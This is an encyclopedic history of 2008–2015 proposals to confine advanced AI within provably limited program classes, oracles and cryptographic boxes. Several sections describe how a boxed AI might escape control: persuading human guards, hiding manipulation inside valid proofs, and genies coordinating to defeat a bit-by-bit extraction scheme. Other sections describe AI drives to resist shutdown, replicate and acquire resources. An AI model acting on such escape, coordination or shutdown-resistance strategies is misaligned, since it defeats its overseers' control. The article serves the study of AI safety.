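# Early proposals to build safe AI inside provably limited program classes, 2008–2015

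## Limited programs, formal proof and AI before deep learning

Between 2008 and 2015 a few researchers proposed to make advanced artificial intelligence safe by restricting what kind of program it could be, what it could use, or what it could tell people. They looked for a limited program class, meaning a restricted set of programs for which people can prove or check stated properties of every member. Steve Omohundro, an American computer scientist, planned to start from weak systems with proven limits and use them to design and verify stronger ones. Paul Christiano, a theoretical computer scientist, wanted to accept from an untrusted AI only answers that a machine could check. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, wrote a protocol for confining an AI to an environment from which it can exchange only authorised information. Eric Drexler, an engineer best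 known for his work on nanotechnology, proposed to distil the abilities of powerful AI systems into small problem-solvers.

These plans differ a good deal, but they share a high standard for evidence of safety. Omohundro (2015) argued most bluntly, in *Formal Methods for AI Safety*, that people should have a very convincing argument that an advanced system is safe before they deploy it, and that such an argument, if rigorously correct, is a mathematical proof. He granted that an AI that learned human morality by reinforcement learning (training by reward) might be safe, but objected that nobody would have good enough grounds for believing so.

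### Proving something about a program

Proving a property of a program means showing, by logical steps from the program's text, that the property holds whenever the program runs. A very small example is a program that takes the whole numbers *a* and *b* as inputs and never changes them.

```
total = 0
repeat a times:
    repeat b times:
        add 1 to total
```

The program is supposed to multiply *a* by *b*. A programmer can check that it gives 12 for 3 and 4, but there are infinitely many pairs of numbers, so covering them all takes a proof. The total starts at 0, which is *b* × 0. Each run of the inner loop adds *b*, so if the total is *b* × *i* after *i* passes of the outer loop, it is *b* × (*i* + 1) after the next pass. By induction (the rule that a fact is true of every whole number if it is true of 0 and if, whenever it is true of one number, it is also true of the next), the total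 after *a* passes is *b* × *a*.

The statement "for all whole numbers *a* and *b*, the final total is *a* × *b*" is the specification. A formal specification states in a logical language what a program must or must not do, and a proof can show only that the program meets it. If a programmer specifies only that a sorting program's output must be in increasing order, a program that discards its input and returns an empty list meets the specification. The programmer must also specify that the output contains exactly the items of the input, because a proof cannot supply a missing requirement.

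Formal verification is a machine-checked mathematical proof that a program meets a written specification. A machine checks the proof because proofs about real software are long and tedious, and people make mistakes in them. The proof checker is a small program that confirms each step, whoever or whatever wrote the proof. Finding a proof may take ingenuity, luck or an enormous search, but checking one only requires comparing each line with a short list of permitted moves, such as induction or substituting equals for equals. The checker's size depends on the length of that list, so a longer proof takes more time to check but doesn't need a larger checker. *A new 'golden age' of mathematics may be dawning*, a 2026 essay, mentions proofs that can grow to petabytes (a petabyte is a million gigabytes), which no person could read.

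Someone who relies on a checked proof has to trust the checker, the computer that runs it and the specification, but not the proof's author.

David Turner's *Church's Thesis and Functional Programming* (2006) describes a family of languages in which a proposition is a type (a kind of data, like "whole number" or "list") and a proof of the proposition is a program that produces data of that type. Checking a proof is then the same as type checking, which compilers do to catch errors such as adding a number to a list. The proof systems NuPRL and Coq are both based on this correspondence.

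Formal methods were in use long before 2008. The Dutch mathematician de Bruijn had developed the proof language Automath by 1967, and Intel took up formal methods after it wrote off $475 million over a division error in its Pentium chip. By 2015 Omohundro counted more than a hundred formal methods systems, whose results included verified compilers and operating systems. He still considered the world's computing infrastructure as a whole "woefully buggy, insecure, and sloppy".

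### Loops with and without a known end

A reader can also work out from the multiplication program's text, before running it, how many steps it will take. If *a* is 100 and *b* is 50, it takes one step to set the total to zero and then performs 5,000 additions, so it will stop after 5,001 steps. The next program is no longer than this one, and it starts from any positive whole number *n*.

```
repeat until n = 1:
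    if n is even, halve it
    otherwise, triple it and add 1
```

Starting from 26, this loop reaches 1 in ten passes, but starting from 27 it takes 111. Every starting number anyone has tried eventually leads to 1, but as of 2026 no mathematician has proved that every number does, so nobody can say for certain that the program always finishes. The difficulty comes from the word "until", which makes the number of passes depend on what happens along the way, whereas each loop in the multiplication program has a definite number of passes before it begins.

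In 1967, Meyer and Ritchie's *The complexity of loop programs* studied a language in which the number of times a loop repeats is fixed when the loop begins. Loop programs store whole numbers in registers, which are named storage places. A program can copy one register to another, add 1 to a register, set a register to zero, and repeat a block of instructions as many times as the number in a given register. Changing that register inside the block doesn't change the number of repetitions, so every Loop program halts.

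A reader can also calculate a ceiling on a program's running time from two features of its text, the number of instructions and how deeply the loops nest. The calculation starts with the largest input and applies a certain function repeatedly, once for every instruction in the program. For loops without nesting, the function roughly doubles a number. For loops nested two deep, it turns *x* into 2 to the power *x*, and for three deep, into a tower of *x* twos, each the exponent of the one below. These ceilings are very loose. The multiplication program has six instructions in Meyer and Ritchie's notation, so the calculation for the inputs 100 and 50 starts at 100 and replaces *x* by 2 to the power *x* six times, while the true figure is 5,001. The ceiling is so high because it must also hold for programs with the same length and nesting depth in which early loops increase the registers that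 control later ones.

Loop programs form a total language, meaning one in which every program is guaranteed to finish. Python, C and nearly every other language in daily use are Turing-complete, so programmers can write any computable function in them, but can also write programs that never stop. Turner pointed out that no language can have the first feature without the second, because the unboundedness it needs to express every computable function also allows programs to run forever.

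### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

The halting problem is the task of deciding, for any program and any input, whether the program will eventually stop. No algorithm can do this correctly in every case. The proof goes back to Alan Turing's work of 1936.

Suppose a program H could always correctly determine whether a given program halts on a given input. A programmer could then write a second program, D, which takes a program's text as input and uses H to check whether that program halts when run on its own text. If H's answer is yes, D loops forever, and if the answer is no, D halts. When D is run on its own text, it therefore halts exactly when H's answer is that it does not. This contradicts the assumption that H is always correct, so H cannot exist.

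Computer scientists call a yes-or-no question of this sort undecidable, meaning that no single algorithm answers it correctly for every input. People can still settle whether a particular program halts, as the multiplication example shows, or write an algorithm that settles the question for many programs and gives no answer for the rest.

In his 1951 doctoral dissertation, Henry Gordon Rice extended the undecidability of halting to every non-trivial property of what programs compute. This result, known as Rice's theorem, means that no algorithm can decide such a property for all programs. A property is non-trivial if some programs have it and others lack it. What a program computes is the relation between its inputs and outputs, as distinct from its text or the steps it takes. Some properties of the text or the steps are easy to decide. One can read a program to see whether it contains a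 certain instruction, or run it for five steps to see whether it stops within that limit on a given input.

Any checker for such a property could be used to solve the halting problem. Suppose a checker could always tell correctly whether a program squares its input. To find out whether some program halts on a particular input, one can write a new program that runs the old one on that input, discards the result, and then squares the number it was given itself. The new program squares its input if the old one halts, and otherwise produces nothing. The checker's result for the new program would therefore reveal whether the old one halts, which no algorithm can do in general. A similar construction works for programs that compute square roots or a monthly payroll. Researchers have disputed since 2010 what the theorem means for AI safety. Mathematically, it rules out a single procedure that works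 for all programs, but it leaves open both proofs about individual programs and procedures for a narrower class of them.

### What a total language costs

In *Elementary Strong Functional Programming*, Turner (1995) argued that programmers should at least consider limiting themselves to total languages. He described a choice between "security", where all programs terminate, and "universality", where a language can express every terminating program along with "silly programs" that never end. He suspected that computing had been wrong to choose universality four decades earlier.

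His own proposal has three rules. Every basic operation must return a result for every input, so even 0 divided by 0 returns 0. Programs may not use certain circular definitions of data. And a function may call itself only on a smaller component of its input, so the calls must eventually stop because the input is finite. A compiler can enforce these rules by inspecting the form of the program, and the programmer never has to write a proof of termination.

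The drawback of a total language is that it cannot express every program. In particular, it cannot express its own interpreter, which would run any program in the language. The programs that turn one whole number into another can be numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on. If the language contained its own interpreter, a programmer could use it to write a program that takes a number *n*, runs program *n* on input *n*, and adds 1 to the result. This program would always finish and would be written in the language, so it would have to be on the list. But it differs from program 0 on input 0, from program 1 on input 1, and so on, so it cannot be on the list, and the interpreter cannot exist in the language. Turner thought this limitation was acceptable. A somewhat stronger total language can interpret the weaker one, a stronger one still can interpret that, and nothing prevents a total language from expressing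 its own compiler, which translates programs without running them.

In Turner's experience, around 80 per cent of the algorithms people normally write already obeyed his rules, and he conjectured that with practice programmers could recast the rest without making them slower. For programs that run indefinitely, such as operating systems, he added a separate kind of potentially infinite data, with a rule that the program must keep producing output. He also described a method he called a sledge-hammer. If a programmer can calculate an upper limit on the steps an algorithm needs, adding a counter that counts down from that limit makes the algorithm fit the rules. Even the halving-and-tripling loop becomes total once it reads "repeat until *n* = 1, or until 1,000 passes are up", though it may now stop without reaching 1.

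A guarantee that a program will finish also doesn't ensure that it will finish in a useful amount of time. Meyer and Ritchie pointed out that some Loop programs with deeply nested loops might as well contain an infinite loop, since on any input larger than two they would outlast the Milky Way. Some questions about Loop programs are also undecidable. Once loops nest three deep or more, no algorithm can tell in every case whether a program belongs to a faster category than its nesting suggests. Ben-Amram and Pineles (2014) studied a different class, flowcharts with added information about their loops, and found a method that always decides correctly whether the running time stays within a polynomial of the input (its square or cube, for example). That question is undecidable for a Turing-complete language. Restricting the language therefore doesn't make proofs easy by itself, and a designer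 has to choose a class that suits the particular property they want to prove.

### AI as source code, and four ways to limit it

Around 2008, many people who thought about advanced AI imagined it as source code that programmers would write and read, and that the AI itself might one day rewrite. Deep learning, in which training sets millions of numbers inside a neural network and programmers don't write the resulting behaviour as code, did not yet dominate the field. If an AI is written as source code, it seems natural to use tools that prove things about programs.

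Omohundro (2007) gave a reason to want proofs in *The Basic AI Drives*, which appeared in conference proceedings in February 2008. He argued that almost any sufficiently advanced system with a goal will seek resources and resist shutdown unless its designers counteract those tendencies, because more resources help with nearly every goal and a system that is switched off can achieve none. For example, a robot whose only goal is to win at chess cannot play once someone unplugs it. Omohundro (2009) applied the argument to neural networks as much as to theorem provers in *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of his conference presentation. The danger he described was therefore not limited to hand-written code, although the remedies he and others later proposed mostly suited such code.

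A designer who accepts this argument has four different things to limit, and it is easy to run them together.

Writing an AI in a total language rules out endless computation and makes some other properties easier to prove. It does not control what happens to the output, so a program that always finishes can still send a harmful command.

The designer can instead limit the resources the program may use, such as processor time, memory, energy or the machines it may run on. This also works on Turing-complete programs, because an operating system can stop any program after a million steps without anyone understanding what the program was doing. The designer then has to prove that the operating system enforces the limit. Most of the early restrictions that Omohundro listed in 2015 are close to this approach: the system must run only on specified hardware, stay within its allocated resources and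 not replicate autonomously. He chose them partly because they are simple to specify. He wrote that safety properties for systems that engage directly with the world were harder, and he left them for later.

His list also includes a ban on uncontrolled self-improvement, which is a limit on the changes a program may make to itself. A proof about a program applies to the text that somebody examined, and if the program rewrites that text the proof lapses. Designers can forbid rewriting altogether, or they can require a fresh proof for every successor, meaning any system that an earlier AI system designs or any program that it rewrites. In his 2008 talk Omohundro doubted that simple prohibitions would hold. A system that could not touch its own source code might build another agent to do the forbidden work, or run an interpreter on top of itself and make its changes there. (In a total language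 that interpreter could not run the whole language, though it could run a weaker one.)

The last option is to limit the answers the AI may give. An oracle is an AI that only answers questions, and a designer can restrict its answers further, for instance to yes or no, or to mathematical claims with proofs. The AI itself can then be a Turing-complete program that nobody understands, as long as people receive only output that a proof checker has accepted.

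## 2008–2010: Oracles and answers that a program can check

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American researcher who had been writing about the dangers of advanced AI for years, argued in *Dreams of Friendliness* (2008) that even an AI that only answers questions needs goals in order to think at all. He wrote it as a general reply to people worried about powerful AI, who often suggested building such a system, called an oracle. An oracle would seem to need no goals, so nobody would have to solve the hard problem of giving it good ones. Yudkowsky replied that to answer a hard question, an oracle has to choose what to learn, interpret its data, pick one answer from an enormous number of possible responses and perhaps improve its own code. Something must steer this work towards good answers, and whatever does so is a goal, even if nobody calls it one.

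Yudkowsky thought people miss this because answering feels effortless. Someone who glances at a watch and answers "7:30" doesn't feel that they are pursuing a goal, although they had to buy the watch and, as an infant, learn to turn their head. An AI built to answer questions might pursue that goal in ways its designers never imagined, such as filling the universe with tiny users who ask tiny, easy questions.

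He had also heard the usual fixes. One is to seal the AI in a box so that it can affect the world only by talking to people, but a superintelligence might talk them into almost anything. Another is to attach an infinite penalty to any effect on the world apart from the answers, but every computation has physical effects. A spinning hard drive moves nearby objects by about the width of a neutron, and chaotic physics can magnify such small disturbances. Every action would then carry the same infinite penalty, so the AI's goal would give it no basis for choosing between them.

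Yudkowsky did not claim that an oracle was impossible. In a comment under the post, he said that every year or so he reconsidered how much safety an oracle would provide, because the philosopher Nick Bostrom thought the idea might be important. He concluded that the proper name was "Friendly Oracle AI" ("friendly" was his word for an AI whose goals are good for people), because its designers could not skip any of the theory or the proofs. Another commenter on *Dreams of Friendliness* worried that a rival with an AI that acts by itself could overtake an oracle, which has to wait for people to read and act on its advice. Someone replied that if researchers can cooperate on safety at all, they can also agree to build only oracles.

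Most of these objections concern an oracle that answers questions in ordinary language for people to read. Yudkowsky's example was the question "What is the code of an AI that always does the right thing?", which no oracle could answer unless its designers had already defined the right thing. A mathematical theorem is different because a proof checker can judge the answer, so no person has to be persuaded. Paul Christiano explored this possibility in two posts in December 2010 on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI.

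### A box made of cryptography

In his 2010 post *Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI*, Christiano imagined that someone has the design of a self-improving AI called Hal, which is extremely capable but which nobody can show to be friendly. He supposed, "optimistically", that researchers have also found a class of programs whose friendly behaviour a machine can verify automatically. They could then ask Hal for a program in this class and discard anything else it produced.

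But they would have to run Hal first. Even if nobody reads Hal's output, the computer running it gives off heat and electromagnetic radiation, and Christiano thought it was hard to know what a superintelligence could do with those. He therefore proposed running Hal under homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer work on encrypted data without decrypting it.

A simple example with addition shows the principle. Alice can have Bob add 3 and 4 without revealing either number or their sum to him. She adds a secret number to each, 58 to the first and 91 to the second, and gives Bob 61 and 95. Bob adds them and returns 156. Alice subtracts the total of her two secret numbers, 149, and gets 7.

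Alice's trick works only for addition. A fully homomorphic scheme allows any computation, because it can carry out the simple logical operations, such as AND and OR, from which all computing is built. The cryptographer Craig Gentry had recently shown that such a scheme exists if a certain problem about lattices (regular grids of points) is too hard to solve in practice. Some readers objected that the method hides data but not programs. Christiano answered that a program is data for the interpreter that runs it. One can encrypt Hal's source code and give it to an ordinary interpreter, which performs every step without revealing what the step does.

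The procedure has four steps.

1. The researchers encrypt Hal, together with the information it needs, and run it for a fixed time. Hal may write one message, which stays encrypted.
2. They destroy Hal and keep the message.
3. They run the friendliness check on the message, still under encryption, and decrypt a single bit, which tells them whether the message is the code of a certifiably friendly AI.
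4. If it isn't, they do nothing more. If it is, they run the new AI under encryption and decrypt only what that AI outputs.

The argument for the box's security is common in cryptography. If Hal could affect the world in a way that any computer could detect, an observer could use the effect to tell an encrypted run of Hal from an encrypted run of a harmless program. That would break the encryption, which by assumption nobody can do in a reasonable time. The assumption covers every efficient method, including those nobody has thought of, so Hal's intelligence doesn't help it. The assumption might be false, and Christiano acknowledged that nobody had proved the lattice problem hard.

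The secret key is another weak point, because a curious operator could use it to read a message that had failed the check, and a computer that handles the key may leak traces of it. Christiano suggested destroying the key and keeping a limited key that could decrypt only the output of a certified AI. He thought this was probably impossible with ordinary computers, but perhaps possible with quantum ones.

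The box would also be extremely slow. Christiano guessed that one operation on a modern processor would take about 300 encrypted operations, and that a program would run "only a couple billion times slower" with the cryptography of the day and specialised hardware. He hoped researchers could eventually reduce the slowdown to a factor of about a hundred. Several years later he wrote that the cryptography in the post was fine, but he no longer endorsed the idea or found it interesting.

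### What the checker would have to certify

One reader worried more about the friendliness check than about the box, and Christiano agreed that the check was the weak point. Checking that an AI is friendly can seem at least as hard as building a friendly one. Christiano replied in a comment that the verifier only needs to handle "source code of an arbitrarily special form", not all source code. He argued that anyone who can ever prove an AI friendly will need something at least this strong, so a verifier is the least that a friendliness researcher could hope for.

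A verifier of this sort can reject any number of friendly programs as long as it never accepts an unfriendly one, so Rice's theorem doesn't rule it out.

Another commenter on *Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI* developed Christiano's point that any theory of friendliness should yield a proof system for some restricted class of programs. If the theory describes changes that always keep a friendly program friendly, the class contains every program derivable from a known friendly program by a sequence of those changes. The boxed AI would have to supply the sequence along with the program, and the checker would only confirm that each step was on the permitted list. Someone else in the thread imagined a system of equations whose every solution encodes a friendly AI. Solving the equations might be far beyond human ability, but anyone could check a proposed solution by plugging it in.

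Both suggestions show what a certifiable class of programs could look like, but neither commenter could offer a known friendly program, a permitted change or an equation. As one sceptic in the thread wrote, "The problem isn't proving the theorems, it's choosing the axioms."

Yudkowsky objected on different grounds. The box is useful only if people can build a hostile superintelligence and verify a friendly mind that it constructs, but cannot build a friendly AI directly, and he considered this combination very unlikely. The proofs he had in mind begin with a fairly stupid system built by people who mean well. The AI proves certain things before each change to itself, so that its programmers' good intentions survive even a billion self-modifications. Löb's theorem, which limits what a formal theory can prove about its own reliability, complicates this plan. Such proofs can only preserve good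 intentions that are already present, and a finished AI from a hostile source has no trustworthy starting point. Yudkowsky expected that certifying one would take considerably stronger techniques.

In reply, Christiano said it was very unlikely that people would learn to build a friendly AI before they could build a hostile one. He said that he and Yudkowsky might both be right, "and then we are in trouble". He also thought Yudkowsky underestimated how much it would help to have a superintelligence write the proof. People would need a formal language that can express friendliness and a checker for proofs in that language, but not techniques for finding the proof themselves. In a note he added to the post, Christiano conceded that certifying friendliness is probably incredibly difficult, but he thought it was likely to be significantly easier than finding a friendly AI. He also acknowledged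 that just stating friendliness in a formal language might be as hard as the original problem.

Checking a proof is usually much easier than finding one, but if the specification leaves something out, it matters again who wrote the proof, because a hostile superintelligence can search for a program that meets the specification and still does harm. One participant similarly argued that even if the verifier accepted invalid proofs only very rarely, the result would be disastrous when a superhuman mind was looking for those proofs. Another proposed using several checkers. If each of two checkers has a 50 per cent chance of containing a flaw the AI can exploit, and the flaws are independent, there is only a 25 per cent chance that the AI can fool both. A sceptic asked how anyone could know that the flaws were independent.

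In the same note, Christiano pointed out that a boxed AI could be used for purposes other than friendliness. People could ask it to solve any problem with a unique answer that a machine can verify, and look at the answer only if it passed. If a problem has several correct answers, the AI gains some influence because it can choose which one people see. His second post tried to remove that choice.

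### Extracting a proof one bit at a time

*What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?* (Christiano, 2010) represents an unfriendly AI as a brilliant genie who hates humanity and is kept in a bottle. A filter on the bottle can inspect and block everything the genie sends. The owner can make new genies at will, and can either destroy a genie or release it into another world, from which it cannot reach ours. The genie cares more about being released than about harming people, so the owner can bargain with it.

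Suppose the owner wants a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an unsolved problem about prime numbers. A proof checker can serve as the filter and let through only valid proofs. But any provable theorem has many proofs, and the genie could pick one whose wording also contains a threat or manipulation. The checker would still accept it because the proof is valid.

Christiano's solution was to let out only one bit at a time. The genie sends its proof to the checker, and the owner learns only whether the checker accepted it. The checker takes messages for a fixed period, such as ten minutes, and always reports at the end, so that the genie cannot send signals through its timing. The owner releases the genie if the checker accepts the proof and destroys it otherwise. The genie cannot fake acceptance, since it would have to supply a valid proof, and if it can find a suitable proof, it has a strong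 incentive to submit it. Yampolskiy later also proposed restricting an AI to yes-or-no questions.

The owner can recover a whole proof from such answers by first asking for its length and then for each bit. For example, suppose the shortest proofs the genies can find are five bits long, and there are exactly three: 10010, 10110 and 11001. Each question goes to a new genie.

| Question | Can you find a proof that is… | Answer | What the owner now knows |
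|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | 1, 2, 3 or 4 bits long? (one question for each length) | no, four times | it has more than 4 bits |
| 5 | 5 bits long? | yes | it has 5 bits |
| 6 | 5 bits long and begins with 0? | no | 1 _ _ _ _ |
| 7 | 5 bits long and begins with 10? | yes | 1 0 _ _ _ |
| 8 | 5 bits long and begins with 100? | yes | 1 0 0 _ _ |
| 9 | 5 bits long and begins with 1000? | no | 1 0 0 1 _ |
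| 10 | exactly 10010? | yes | 1 0 0 1 0 |

The owner ends up with 10010, the first in dictionary order among the shortest proofs the genies can find. The procedure takes two questions per bit, one to establish the length and one to establish the bit's value, so these five bits took ten questions. The owner could have tried all 32 possibilities for a proof this short. A 100-bit proof would take 200 questions, whereas there are about 10³⁰ strings of that length.

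If every genie does its best, the questions alone determine which proof comes out. Christiano wrote that the genie had no influence over the choice in a strong sense, though one that is hard to formalise. He added that this protects people only from a harmful answer that the genie deliberately chose. If almost every cure for cancer that meets the owner's written requirements would also wipe out humanity, the procedure will probably deliver one of those.

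Two questions per bit is too slow for a long proof, so Christiano sketched a faster version that needs about 80 questions for a proof a trillion symbols long. The owner finds the proof's length by repeated halving, first asking whether a genie can find a proof shorter than half a trillion symbols, then narrowing the range the same way. Forty halvings are enough because 2⁴⁰ is about a trillion.

That leaves an unknown, possibly huge number of proofs of the right length. The owner adds random requirements that each rule out about half of all candidates, such as requiring a randomly chosen set of the proof's bits to contain an even number of 1s. If there are 1,000 proofs, ten such requirements leave about one. The owner doesn't know how many requirements to add, but can find the right number with about forty more halvings. Only one proof that the genie can find should then pass the filter, so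 it is safe to let the whole message out. This version gives the owner a random proof, while the slower one gives the first in dictionary order.

Christiano suggested building a real genie by making an AI that cares only about having its reward button pressed before its punishment button. He thought this goal was much easier to specify than friendliness. He ended the post by saying that he did not consider AI boxing a good idea. He still thought it was worth studying, because people may not control when a dangerous AI becomes possible, and because working through the difficulties carefully might teach researchers how to design AI that is safe by nature.

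### Why Christiano withdrew the scheme

The scheme depends on each genie handing over a proof whenever it can. In the comments on *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?*, Yudkowsky objected that the genies might cooperate even if they could never communicate. He appealed to timeless decision theory, his own account of rational choice, in which an agent considers that similar agents are reasoning the same way and will reach matching decisions. Each genie can work out that it is one of a series and choose the plan the others would also choose.

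The five-bit example shows how little the genies need to cooperate. Suppose 11001 is a valid proof that contains a message that would trick its reader into setting a later genie free. The genie that receives question 7 could supply 10010, but it gives a false "no" by sending nothing, and accepts destruction. The owner concludes that the second bit is 1. The remaining genies can then answer truthfully, and the owner arrives at 11001, the proof the genies chose.

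Christiano at first defended the scheme. He did not mind if the genies talked freely, because he thought none of them had a reason to make the sacrifice. The genie at question 7 would suffer the worst fate it knows, and nothing later genies did could make up for that. A commenter called jimrandomh agreed that this followed from Christiano's assumptions but doubted that a real AI would fit them. For example, an AI that took over the world might find a way to undo its own punishment. Vladimir Nesov, another forum regular, argued that the genies will coordinate to gain control of the real world if it has any value to them, and that one should think of them as making a single decision together.

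Christiano later accepted that this was the sticking point. In an edit to the post, he compared his argument to one about Newcomb's problem, a puzzle in decision theory. A very reliable predictor offers a player two boxes. The open box holds $1,000, and the closed box holds $1 million if the predictor expected the player to take only that box, and otherwise nothing. The money is already in place, so taking both boxes always seems to bring $1,000 more, yet players who reason this way nearly always leave with only $1,000. Christiano wrote that one could use logic like his post's to claim that a rational AI will always take both boxes, which he did not believe. More generally, nobody knew how to prove a theorem of the form "a rational agent will do X". Even an AI that wants its reward button pressed might not press it if it suspected that it was a simulation and that the real button would be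 pressed only if the simulated AI did not press its own.

Two other commenters took the objection further. cousin_it pointed out that an AI considering many possible worlds beyond its box could do strange things, such as conspiring with AIs it has never met or acting at the exact moment its owner is about to switch it off. Around 2012 Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his work on cryptography and decision theory, asked whether Christiano still believed the argument. A genie might commit to cooperating before it has looked for a proof, when it doesn't yet know whether it will win or lose. A joint plan can then look attractive, even though some genie will die as a result. Christiano answered that he had learned much since writing the post and that the scheme didn't work. He added a second edit to the post saying so and referring readers to Wei Dai's and cousin_it's comments.

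Even after the withdrawal, a "yes" still requires a valid proof, so the genies cannot make the owner believe a false theorem. In the same reply, Christiano judged that his earlier post on the box had "held up surprisingly well". But the claim that the AI cannot influence which valid answer people receive failed. Jacob Steinhardt, commenting as jsteinhardt, had suggested asking only questions with one correct answer, so the genies could only give it or withhold it. That works for some calculations, but most theorems, and most claims that a program is safe, have many proofs.

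### The language of the oracle's own code

In both of his schemes, Christiano restricted only the AI's answers. He did not require Hal or the genies to be written in a total language or any other restricted one. When he discussed which languages would suit encryption, his example was Lisp, which is Turing-complete. The schemes had little need for a total language because the operators stop the AI after a fixed time, whether or not it has finished.

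The thread under *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?* did mention a restricted language, but for the checker. A commenter had claimed that Gödel's incompleteness theorem makes a secure filter impossible. The theorem shows that any consistent formal system able to express basic arithmetic can neither prove nor disprove some statements, and the commenter inferred that some message would always make the filter misbehave. Several others replied that he had confused finding proofs with checking them. A checker looks only at the proof it receives, so statements without proofs are not a problem for it. One of them added that proof checking should be possible in a "finite-loop computer language", meaning a total one. This is plausible because the length of the submitted proof limits the work. The checker is also small enough for people to examine closely, and Steinhardt estimated that very good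 programmers of the time left about one error in 10,000 lines.

Outside this debate, Yueh-Hsuan Weng, Chien-Hsun Chen and Chuen-Tsai Sun proposed a formal language in *Toward the Human-Robot Co-Existence Society* (2009) to govern the conduct of robots working among people in homes and public places. They doubted that anything like Isaac Asimov's fictional Three Laws of Robotics could keep such robots safe. Their Legal Machine Language was meant to express legal rules in a form that a robot could process, and programmers could write the rest of the robot's software in any language they liked. Someone would still have to turn a legal word such as "harm" into conditions that a machine can test, just as someone would have to do with "friendly" for Christiano's checker.

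## 2011–2015: Omohundro's plan to build up from provably limited systems

Omohundro, unlike Christiano, wanted to limit the AI system itself and not only its answers. He presented his plan in a 2011 talk, *Design Principles for a Safe and Beneficial AGI Infrastructure*, at a conference on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can handle about as wide a range of problems as a person. He thought making advanced AI safe raised so many subtle questions that people would probably need advanced AI to answer them, which he called a conundrum. He therefore proposed to work in stages, with the limited systems of each stage helping to design the next.

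At the time, Omohundro ran Omai Systems, a start-up that planned to license AI technology. In an interview he posted alongside *Rationally-Shaped Minds* (2011), the abstract of another talk, he compared his approach with sandboxing, which means running a possibly dangerous program in a protected simulation. He was wary of relying on human guards. Yudkowsky had played a boxed AI in several experiments and had persuaded some of his guards to let him out, even though it cost them fairly large sums of real money. Omai Systems was trying instead to put mathematically provable limits on the program.

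### Choosing a mind from a limited class

Omohundro began with the economist's model of a perfectly rational agent. Before each action, the agent considers everything it could do and every sequence of sensations that might follow, then takes the action with the highest expected utility. (Utility measures how desirable an outcome is, and expected utility is the average utility of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.) For *N* moments, *k* possible sensations and *m* possible actions, a direct calculation takes roughly *N* × *k*ᴺ × *m*ᴺ steps. With only two sensations and two actions, it takes about ten million steps for ten moments and about 6 × 10³¹ for fifty.

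No real system has the resources for this, so every real system is somewhat irrational. But evolution, markets or engineers shaped animals, companies and computer programs for a purpose, so they aren't irrational in arbitrary ways. Omohundro modelled them as "rationally-shaped minds". Such a mind is a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of internal states. A perfectly rational designer picks it from a class *C* of machines with certain limits on memory, time and possibly other things.

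The machine starts in some state *m*₀. At each moment *t* it receives a sensation *s*ₜ, moves to a new state *m*ₜ = *T*(*s*ₜ, *m*ₜ₋₁) and takes whatever action *a*ₜ belongs to that state. The designer chooses the machine that solves this problem:

```
over all machines in C, maximise

    Σ  U(s1, ..., sN) × P(s1, ..., sN | a1, ..., aN)
```

The sum runs over every possible sequence of sensations. Each term multiplies *U*, the designer's utility for a sequence, by *P*, the designer's estimate of its probability if the machine responds with the actions *a*₁ to *a*ₙ. The designer calculates this sum for each permitted machine and chooses the one with the highest total.

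One example in Omohundro's *Minds Making Minds* (2011) is a gambling machine with two levers. Suppose, with numbers chosen for illustration, that one lever pays out on 80 per cent of pulls and the other on 20 per cent, and the designer doesn't know which is which. If *C* contains only machines with a single state, the designer has to pick one that always pulls the same lever, and can expect 50 payouts in 100 pulls. If *C* also allows two states, the designer can pick a machine that stays with a lever after a payout and switches after a failure. This machine makes about four fifths of its pulls on the better lever and collects about 68 payouts. With more memory, a machine can keep count of its results and get closer to 80.

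Under very tight bounds on *C*, the best machine in it always does the same thing. As the bounds loosen and the machine has more resources, it reacts to what it senses, then learns, then reasons about models of the world, and eventually redesigns itself. Omohundro argued that in many circumstances such machines have the same drives as perfectly rational agents, including the drives to gain resources and avoid shutdown. But whoever chooses *C* can exclude machines for safety reasons, even if the best remaining machine is less rational than it could have been. He called this "controlled irrationality".

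The class *C* is a limited program class in a strong sense, because each machine has a fixed number of states, so one could in principle find out everything it might do by tracing which states lead to which. But a computer with one gigabyte of memory has 2 to the power of eight billion states, which is too many to list, so a proof has to use the structure of the program instead.

### Five properties and the drives they block

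Omohundro named five properties that people should prove about an early system. Each blocks a drive he had illustrated with a chess robot whose only goal is to win games.

| Property | Drive it blocks | What the chess robot might otherwise do |
|---|---|---|
| The program runs only on specified hardware | Replication and dispersal | Copy itself to other places, so that no single accident can end its play |
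| It uses only specified resources | Resource acquisition | Break into computers, or steal money for chess lessons |
| It reliably shuts down in specified conditions | Self-protection | Stop anyone who tries to unplug it |
| It improves itself only in specified ways | Efficiency and self-improvement | Redesign itself into a system that nobody has examined |
| Any computation it starts obeys the same limits | All of these drives, pursued through a proxy | Build another program to do what it may not do itself |

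All five concern a program and its computer, so people can state them without defining "harm" or "human". None of them makes the chess robot accept a new goal. It would resist switching to checkers, for example, because every game of checkers takes time away from chess. But operators who can reliably shut the robot down can replace it with one that has a different goal.

Omohundro (2013) returned to the list in *We can build safe systems using mathematical proof*. He left out the rule about computations that the program starts and added that any self-improvement must keep the other limits in place. He thought these limits would help a great deal, because a system that cannot gain resources cannot act on most of its drives. He also suggested a general fallback of making the system shut itself down whenever it finds conditions outside narrow bounds.

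In his 2011 talks, Omohundro had described provable limits of this kind as the immediate step. Choosing a system's preferences would follow in the medium term, and in the long term societies would need laws, monitoring and policing for AI systems.

### From S1 to S2 and S3

Omohundro called the initial limited systems S1 and their successors S2, S3 and so on. The roadmap in his 2011 slides goes as follows.

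1. People build S1 and prove its safety properties on ordinary hardware.
2. S1 designs new hardware for S2, which people can describe more accurately in a formal model.
3. S1 designs S2, which has fewer constraints than S1 but stronger formal guarantees.
4. S2 improves on these designs and designs S3, and the process continues.

S1 should also help with the much broader tasks of designing a "global immune system" against accidents and malicious AI, a social contract between AI systems and people, and utility functions that represent human values.

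By 2013 Omohundro was calling the plan the Safe-AI Scaffolding Strategy. *The Safe-AI Scaffolding Strategy is a positive way forward* (Omohundro 2013) compares the limited systems to the wooden forms ancient builders used to hold up a stone arch, which falls down if it is only half-built. The builders laid the stones over the form and took it away once the arch was complete and stable. The full argument appeared in a journal as *Autonomous technology and the greater human good* (2014), after a preprint and a series of blog posts in February 2013.

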